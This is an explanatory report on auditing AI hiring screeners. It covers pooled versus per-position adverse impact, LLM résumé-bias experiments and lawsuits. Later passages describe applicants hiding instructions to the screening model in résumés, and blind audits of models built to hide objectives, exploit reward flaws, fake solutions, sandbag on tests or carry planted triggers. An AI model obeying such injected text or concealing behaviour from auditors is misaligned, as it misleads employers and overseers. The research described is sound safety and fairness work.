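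Other researchers try to measure rare behavior itself. One approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one response in ten is somewhat bad, one in ten of those is worse, and so on, four such steps lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. But each step needs a "somewhat bad" result to build on. If the screener treats a break of 23 months normally and rejects every woman with a break of 25, the auditor can't tell from the result at 23 months that a slightly longer break leads to rejection. A learned model whose scores fall gradually as breaks get longer would be easier to catch this way.

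Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast a model's behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries. Their method probably has the same weakness, because a rule that is either on or off has little visible effect until someone meets its condition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. However, it estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. The career-break screener rejects the same woman every time, so the hard part is knowing to test an application like hers.

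A method based on betting may fit a hiring audit best. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor can choose each case in light of the previous ones and stop at any time, which would normally invalidate a significance test. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the system will fail. Suppose the claim being tested is that the screener advances at least half of the women in any sizable group. The auditor picks women with long career breaks, and the bet multiplies the money by 1.8 for each rejection and by 0.2 for each woman who advances. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Against the career-break screener, six rejections in a row turn $1 into $34, which is enough to reject the claim.

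In the researchers' simulations, 15 to 25 cases were typically enough for an auditor who knew where the weakness was. An automated auditor that had to learn where to look needed more, but still did much better than one that sampled evenly across known groups. The researchers also tried their method on software that extracts information such as housing problems from medical notes. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories the software handled worst, without being told which they were.

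These experiments tested for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of cases. If half of all applicants are women, women with long career breaks make up only 0.5% of applicants, so an auditor would need a larger budget or a better idea of where to look. In the simulations, auditors with a poor search strategy often passed flawed systems. Those results were statistically valid because a pass certified only that the particular auditor had not found the problem.

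## What records from a deployed tool reveal

The pymetrics records show how much an average can hide in a hiring tool that employers were using. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics's models had scored. The applications came from 3.4 million people, who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. More than half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis.

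For each application, the researchers knew the date, the position, the employer, the model, the score and the recommendation. They also had each applicant's gameplay measurements and, for some applicants, sex and race. This is the second level of access, one above what Local Law 144's calculations need.

### How the researchers tested each position

The researchers treated every position as a separate hiring process, because the federal guidelines define adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. To judge significance, they compared the group with whichever group had the highest selection rate for that position:

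*z* = (*s₁* − *s₂*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)]

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 20 of 50 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 0.67 and *z* is about 2.5, so the position counts. With half as many applicants and the same rates, *z* falls to 1.8 and the position doesn't count, although the tool is no fairer.

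The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82.

### Pooled results and results by position

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
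|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The pooled ratios are well above the four-fifths threshold, but about one in four applications from Black candidates went to a position with adverse impact on Black applicants.

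The last column counts applications, which press summaries tend to confuse with applicants. Even *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. The paper's figures for applicants are higher: 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. The average shortfall for Asian applicants was 25 points.

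Differences by sex were much rarer. Seventeen positions had adverse impact on women and one had adverse impact on men.

An auditor who merges similar jobs to get a larger sample can still miss adverse impact at individual positions. In business and financial occupations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, although 16 of the 115 positions tested had adverse impact on them. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratio was 0.81, with adverse impact at eight of 48 positions. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose overall ratio fell below 0.8, which it did for both Black and Asian applicants.

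### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explain the difference by asking readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With some invented numbers, the two gaps cancel exactly:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67, for White applicants |
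| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00, no gap |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, and the pooled result is perfect.

Pooling can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has an opposite gap. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of White applicants and 80% of Black applicants, while the finance model recommends 40% of White applicants and 24% of Black applicants. If White applicants split evenly between the two jobs, 60% of them are recommended overall. If 80% of Black applicants apply to the warehouse and the rest apply to finance, about 69% of them are recommended. The tool appears to favor Black applicants in the pooled figures, even though neither model favors them and their impact ratio in finance is 0.6.

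Most of the effect at pymetrics looks like ordinary dilution. Exact cancellation was probably not the main cause, because it should have produced many positions with adverse impact on White applicants, and the researchers found four. Averaged over the roughly 155,000 applications from Black candidates, the 11,513 missing recommendations come to about 7 percentage points. The pooled gap between White and Black applicants was slightly smaller, at 5.8 points, so the remaining positions must have offset some of the shortfall. Perhaps Black applicants did a little better in those positions, or applied more often to jobs where most people advance.

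In BABL AI's 2025 audit of the same product, every impact ratio was above 0.9. The older records give almost the same ratios when pooled, yet they include 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. The 2025 figures are for different applicants, and there may have been no adverse impact in individual positions, but the figures can't rule it out.

### A segment trigger, but not a rare one

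This is the clearest real case of a segment trigger that an aggregate audit would miss. The harm depended on which job a person applied for, and a calculation of the kind New York permits would have shown no problem. pymetrics's own researchers had published pooled ratios and found nothing that called for scrutiny.

The trigger was easy to find, though, once someone had the records and looked. Position was already a column in the data, so the researchers only had to calculate the ratio separately for each position. The affected positions received 26% of Black candidates' applications, so the trigger rate, *q*, was 26%, compared with 1% for the career-break screener.

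The same method would not catch the career-break screener, because the auditor would still be averaging over everyone who applied for each job. If 1% of the women who apply for each job have had a long break, a breakdown by position would show no problem in any of the 1,746 positions. The rule would show up only for a job that attracts many such women, such as a program for people returning to work.

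The study doesn't explain what caused the gaps. The games contain no explicit demographic information, but some models may have given higher scores to a style of play that is less common in some groups. It is also unclear how these positions passed pymetrics's own four-fifths check, which had worked in the projects that the 2021 audit examined. Perhaps the applicants differed from the sample used in the company's check. The records also contain only 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model that passed the check for one job may have screened quite different applicants for another.

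### Limits of the study

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race fare differently from those who report it.

The missing data also left 974 positions, more than half, without a test for Black applicants. Some of the remaining tests were weak. The average position had about 89 applications from people who reported being Black and 365 from people who reported being White. With those numbers, the significance test would reliably detect a gap only if the impact ratio were about 0.72 or lower, and correcting for multiple tests makes it even less sensitive.

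The researchers applied a US standard to applicants from all over the world. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. US law may therefore not apply to some of the positions with adverse impact.

Even where US law applies, the results don't establish that any employer broke it. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" goes too far, because the study doesn't compare them with the same employers' earlier hiring.

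The results also come from one vendor whose models score games. A tool that reads résumés has far more possible content triggers, and these records provide no evidence about them.

### The same people, scored by other models

Every applicant had an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow people from one employer to another, which no single employer can do. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. Both rates were higher than they would be if the decisions were independent.

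The 4% is the study's best-known figure on this subject, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. The result for four positions is much more reliable, at around 3,600 people. Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could be at a disadvantage for most of a year. An impact ratio would not reveal this if it happened equally often in every group.

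The researchers then asked pymetrics to score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. The scoring worked for 939 applicants, and each was recommended by at least 52 models. People who failed everywhere they applied might therefore have been recommended for other jobs.

Auditors could adapt this method to look for segment triggers. When two jobs have different impact ratios, the cause may be the models or the people who applied. If the auditor runs the same people through both models, any remaining difference must come from the models. Bommasani and colleagues didn't use their simulation this way, and their sample was too small for it. About 4% of applicants reported being Black, so a random sample of a thousand would include fewer than 40 of them, and an auditor would have to sample each group separately.

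### The agreement behind the data

The researchers got the records because pymetrics agreed to share them. As in the 2021 audit, the company could review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it couldn't edit the findings or veto them. The contract, which the researchers published with the paper, also let the company delay publication by another 30 days to file for patents. The contract described the project mainly as a study of whether pymetrics's models rate the same people highly or poorly everywhere, with "various group-level analyses" as an addition.

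Other terms favored the company. Either side could cancel on 30 days' notice. The researchers couldn't share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on December 31, 2025, about five months before the results became public. An outsider who doubts the findings would therefore have to get the records from the vendor.

The company also had the right to start fixing any problems and have the paper describe its efforts, but the paper describes none. Neither pymetrics nor its current owner, Harver, appears to have responded publicly to the findings, nor do the firms that audit hiring tools under Local Law 144.

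DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, has warned employers that the risk did not show up in aggregate data and that US employment law already requires analysis by position. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, which is one reason they want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers.

### What lawsuits have disclosed

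A court can order a company to hand over records it would not share voluntarily. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, in which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, is suing a company whose software handles job applications for thousands of organizations. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. According to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that software made the decision, but an ordinary filter, such as a question about a required license, could reject an applicant as quickly as a learned model.

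In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined. Two months later she ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on its AI features. The list went to an administrator, HR Dive reported, so it is of little use to outside researchers. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Their filing cites a Workday witness who said the system received more than 356 million applications in 2024, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

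Workday opposed the request on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, employers make the decisions, and there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

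After almost four years of litigation, the public still has no selection rates by group for any of these features, so nobody outside the case can calculate even a pooled impact ratio, let alone look for a trigger.

Workday also argues that any claim about employers' use of its features has to be judged job by job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something close to this for statistical analysis, but in litigation it could leave each applicant with a case about one job and too few records to prove it.

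Workday points out that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Applicants' recollections can't establish much either way, but an analyst with real outcomes and ages could check whether older applicants did worse where the features were on. The judge is due to hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

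Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could give applicants more information directly. The suit, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the vendor Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If applicants won the right to see their scores, a woman rejected by the career-break screener would at least learn that her score was low, though not why.

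## Experiments on language models that screen résumés

Most evidence about content triggers in résumés comes from experiments that used general-purpose language models as screeners. Almost none tested a commercial tool.

### How a language-model screener works

A vendor can turn a language model into a screener by writing a suitable prompt, which is the text the model receives. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a prompt with these parts:

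1. the task, which is to decide whether the employer should interview a candidate
2. an instruction not to discriminate
3. the job and a description of the company
4. the résumé
5. in some versions, an instruction to be very selective
6. the form of the answer, such as "Yes" or "No"

Other screeners ask for a score from 1 to 100, or for the better of two candidates.

The model processes all of this as one text rather than adding up fixed points for each qualification, so a change in one part can alter how it treats another. For example, a sentence about company culture could affect how much a hobby counts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites research showing that answers depend on a prompt's format and wording and, when a model compares two candidates, on the order in which they appear. It also cites a recent audit in which order preferences and ties were about as large as the demographic effects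 the auditors were trying to measure.

### Paired tests with thousands of résumés

Economists have long sent employers pairs of fictitious résumés under different names. In a well-known 2004 study, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The same test is much cheaper with a language model, so researchers can run it at far larger scale.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. A pair provides evidence of a gap only if the two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

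This subtraction can hide differences that cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them, but the gap was only 3 points in favor of Black candidates because about 1,460 of those pairs favored the White candidate. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since replacing one White-sounding name with another might also change a borderline decision. The study didn't include that comparison.

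### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks examined whether models that look fair in simple tests stay fair when the prompt is more like a real employer's. In 111 résumés of information technology workers, they changed only the details that signaled race and sex, such as names and pronouns. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four models with public weights. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over all four.

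In the simple version, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's description, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, one of the public models. The commercial models showed a more complicated pattern:

| Prompt | Race gap in commercial models |
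|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| Meta's description, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's description, brief reasoning before the answer | Not measurable |
| Meta's description, brief reasoning, instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returns |

The largest averaged gaps were about 12 points, and gaps reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps remained about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language does not appear to explain them.

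Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the models' explanations. In one pair, the résumé described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same government background against the candidate and recommended rejection. Either explanation would look reasonable to an auditor who saw only that one.

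A company description can therefore act as a segment trigger, even if every employer uses the same model. Mistral advanced about 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. If the two groups' rates were equally far above and below those averages, the impact ratio for the group with the lower rate would be about 0.98 in the simple setting and 0.76 in the realistic one. An employer with enough applicants could detect the larger gap in its own records. In pooled data, employers whose descriptions didn't produce the gap would dilute it.

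#### Removing the bias from inside the model

Since the written instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers compared the average vectors for texts about different groups, such as Black and White people, to find a direction that corresponds to race. They then moved every vector to a neutral point along that direction:

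*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original vector, *u* is the direction (with length 1), and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for sex.

The method usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés signaled race only through a college affiliation. But it had side effects on Gemma-3 12B, which lost almost 4 points on a general knowledge test and advanced 67% of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 54%. The method also requires white-box access, so a vendor that rents another company's model usually can't use it.

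### Replications and newer models

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on the same set of résumés. Five of the models favored women, and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names or similar cues. The gaps were generally 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the original study. The researchers attribute the smaller gaps to having the models reason before answering. They reported only biases that the models' reasoning rarely mentioned, so there may have been others.

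Gao and colleagues found even smaller gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored White candidates. Every later model either showed no significant race gap or favored Black candidates by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

The prompt behind these results was closer to Karvonen and Marks's simple version. It named the company and the job but did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. A model that treats candidates equally under this prompt might not do so under a more realistic one, so the results do not establish that the problem is disappearing.

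The direction of the bias also varies between studies. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés found that leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for an otherwise identical man. An audit of selection rates would measure the hiring advantage but not the pay gap.

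### Gaps that cancel across occupations

Karvonen and Marks tested only IT jobs, so they couldn't see whether the bias varied by occupation. A study published in November 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but that women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

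As in the invented warehouse and finance example, an auditor who pooled all 98 occupations would have found almost nothing.

The study also suggests that hiding names isn't enough. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) adds that the biases build up between writing the résumé and screening it.

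Other research has found a more uniform pattern. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by David Rozado with 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favored women. Rozado had the models compare candidates, while the newer study used scores, which may explain part of the difference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. A result that an auditor gets from one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

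### Triggers inside the résumé

#### Languages, hobbies and ways of speaking

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for bias when screening résumés without names. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and sex. None of the job descriptions required a particular language.

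When the models scored the résumés, all versions for a job should have tied for the top score, but the average group had a version with the top score for only about 30% of jobs. On average, the best and worst groups were 6 points apart. Versions associated with Chinese men usually did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian women tended to do worst.

Language was the main clue to ethnicity. In a separate test with four models, the researchers changed only the stated language, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably narrow the gaps, which grew slightly on average.

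The results show that an ordinary line near the end of a résumé can act as a content trigger. They don't measure how much discrimination real applicants face, because the résumés deliberately used stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men.

How candidates speak may matter too. Tan and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and colleagues that models rated Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones because of linguistic features. *Can AI Judge You?* reports that swapping names associated with gender, caste or region in Indian transcripts had no significant effect, so a test that changed only names would have missed this gap.

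#### Résumés written by AI

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a trigger not directly related to demographics. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

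After adjusting for features such as length, tone and clarity, the researchers found that the larger models chose their own summaries more often than human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The researchers checked three models against human judges, and all three often chose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human ones.

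The study also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten summaries, five written by people and five by the model for the same candidates. The model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Part of this "self-preference" could be a general preference for machine-written prose, since GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own. Two simple changes narrowed the gap. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced it from 82 to 61 points. Combining GPT-4o's vote with those of two small models that had little self-preference reduced it to 30.

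If men and women use AI to write résumés equally often, this trigger leaves the impact ratio at 1, no matter how many people it harms. Xu and colleagues suggest that outside auditors measure the trigger's effect separately.

Rewriting a résumé can change a model's decision even when the auditor isn't comparing human and AI authors. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested versions of résumés that presented the same qualifications differently. Even the models best at identifying strong candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions when the presentation changed.

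#### Hidden instructions

A language model receives the résumé and the employer's instructions as one text, so an applicant can try to add their own instructions, perhaps in white letters that a recruiter won't notice. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden text in résumés from real hiring systems. Some applicants hid instructions to the model, and others hid lists of skills or invented experience. The practice varied with applicants' demographics, industry and type of job.

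If hiding text in a résumé works, applicants who do it gain an advantage over those who don't. An auditor with only a table of outcomes couldn't tell whether a group did well because of its qualifications or because more of its members hid text in their résumés.

### Searching for triggers automatically

An auditor can't try every detail by hand, so Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search. A language model read 30 of the 1,336 résumés and suggested features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the model then wrote résumés with and without it, and the researchers compared the screener's answers. They corrected for the number of features tested. They also stopped testing early when a result was already clear or seemed unlikely to become clear, which saved about a third of the queries.

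Besides biases by race and sex, the search found one that nobody had told the system to look for. One model, QwQ-32B, favored Spanish-speaking candidates by 4 points, although the job didn't call for Spanish.

This approach largely avoids the problem of rarity. For example, an auditor testing the career-break screener could add a long break to every test résumé, raising *q* from 1% to 100%.

The search can still miss a feature that the language model doesn't suggest. Changing one feature at a time is also hard. The researchers rejected 42% of the proposed features in a quality check because the rewritten texts introduced other differences. And a feature may matter only with a particular job or company description, so an auditor would need to repeat the search with several of these descriptions.

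Nobody planted the triggers in these experiments. Researchers found them by changing part of a prompt or résumé and comparing the results, which New York's required calculations don't involve. Even an honest audit with test data could wrongly suggest that a tool is fair if it used a bare prompt, because Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair with bare prompts. An employer could also change the tool's behavior the day after an audit by editing the company description in the prompt, without any update from the vendor.

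### Tests of commercial products

Commercial tools may not work like these experiments. A vendor might extract skills from a résumé before the language model processes it, remove hobbies, combine the model's score with other criteria, or use a newer model. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they left out detailed job descriptions, an important part of real screening. So the sizes of the gaps don't carry over directly to any particular product, and their direction may not either.

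At least one study has tested commercial products. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International examined two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It signed up for free trials as an employer, so it didn't need the vendors' cooperation (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). It created ten identical listings for a technologist job and ten for a legal officer. For each job, it submitted the same CV to all ten listings under different test candidates.

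Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Both platforms also tended to give higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT, even though these left out the employer and university names in the human versions. This is consistent with the preference Xu and colleagues found, but the ChatGPT versions also contained wording from the job description, which could explain the higher scores.

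In reply, Talenteria (2026) said it had since updated its models and scoring, so some results might not apply to the current product. It acknowledged that AI scores can vary and said it was hard to comment conclusively without the test data and settings. Privacy International didn't test for race or sex discrimination, so its results don't show whether either product has the demographic biases found in the laboratory.

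The inconsistent scores make paired tests harder to interpret. The iTutorGroup applicant learned a lot from two applications because the alleged rule would produce the same result every time. But if a screener randomly advances a borderline résumé half the time, two identical applications will get different results half the time. An auditor would have to submit each version repeatedly. If the man's version advanced all five times and the woman's was rejected all five times, chance alone would produce that result only about once in 1,000 tries.

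## Whether auditors can find behavior hidden on purpose

Nobody planted the biases in those résumé experiments. If a vendor built a discriminatory rule into its screener and tried to hide it, the rule would be harder for an auditor to find. No experiment seems to have tested whether auditors can find such a rule in a hiring tool.

The closest evidence comes from blind audits of language models. One team trains a model to misbehave and conceals the behavior, then other people investigate the model without knowing what to look for. Because the first team knows what it hid, it can tell what the auditors missed. When an audit of a real product finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the auditors missed it.

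The models in these experiments are mostly general assistants, which can misbehave in any conversation on any subject, while a hiring screener only receives applications and returns scores. The success rates therefore don't apply directly to hiring, though auditors there would probably face some of the same difficulties.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model whose concealed objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth team, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but one model and four teams can't establish how often such audits work.

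### Success rates across many models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so they could run more than 11,000 audits. They made 56 versions of one language model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to a bias on a single political topic, and the models' answers rarely acknowledged them.

The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the audited model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

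| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and read transcripts of ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, and have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and supply the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

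In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

Tools for inspecting the model's internals were of limited help. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points for the hardest. None of these tools gave the investigator the training data, which may partly explain why access to internals seemed more valuable in the earlier experiment.

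The model being audited mattered as much as the tool used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22% of audits of the hardest. An auditor of a real product wouldn't know which group the product resembled.

One of the 14 behaviors is similar to a trigger in a hiring tool. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this when it only chatted with the model, and looking inside the model didn't help. It succeeded far more often with a tool that had the model write users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 14 of 16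 audits of one version of the model and 15 of 16 of another.

An auditor could try something similar with a résumé screener by having the underlying model write typical applications and checking whether career breaks appear unusually often. But an employer's account normally just accepts a résumé and returns a score, so the auditor would need more direct access to the model. "Black-box" access in these experiments includes several abilities that a hiring auditor with only black-box access wouldn't have.

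Investigators also failed to use evidence they already had. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that examined its internals pointed to programming competitions, but investigators kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. Auditors would have the same difficulty with the career-break screener.

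Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so an investigator could make nine false accusations and still succeed. In this respect, the benchmark is easy on auditors.

### Telling misbehavior from harmless quirks

A hiring auditor must also be able to recognize a tool with no hidden behavior. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input met a hidden condition. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors.

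The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and inspect their internals but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that underperformed.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. This exposed Cedar as underperforming and cleared one of the harmless models. But the team also dropped its correct suspicion of the other underperforming model, so it ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

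With more time, the auditors might have caught the model they missed. When the researchers later trained it on an example of the one task where it underperformed, its score rose by 35 percentage points. But a harmless model had also improved by 10 points on one test, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model's poor performance was deliberate.

The result is weaker evidence against auditors than it appears. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the team probably exaggerated its suspicions, because it could win only by assigning at least 90% confidence to every underperforming model. In an easier trial round, the team did better, catching one of two underperforming models in 40 person-hours and accusing no harmless ones. One team and ten models across both rounds are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

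The most successful technique here would help little in hiring, because it depends on knowing the right answer, and nobody knows for certain which applicants a screener should advance. False alarms are more likely to carry over to hiring audits. Manatal and Talenteria gave different scores to identical CVs, and an auditor who expected deception could mistake that kind of noise for a hidden rule.

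An AI auditor can have the same problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read samples of a model's answers and tried to describe any hidden quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely recognized that a model had no quirk. Instead, it tended to report a vague, benign-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

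### Recovering an unknown trigger

Some methods look for the trigger itself instead of trying to provoke the behavior. They work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Microsoft's scanner searches for training examples memorized by a language model, since some of them may contain the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

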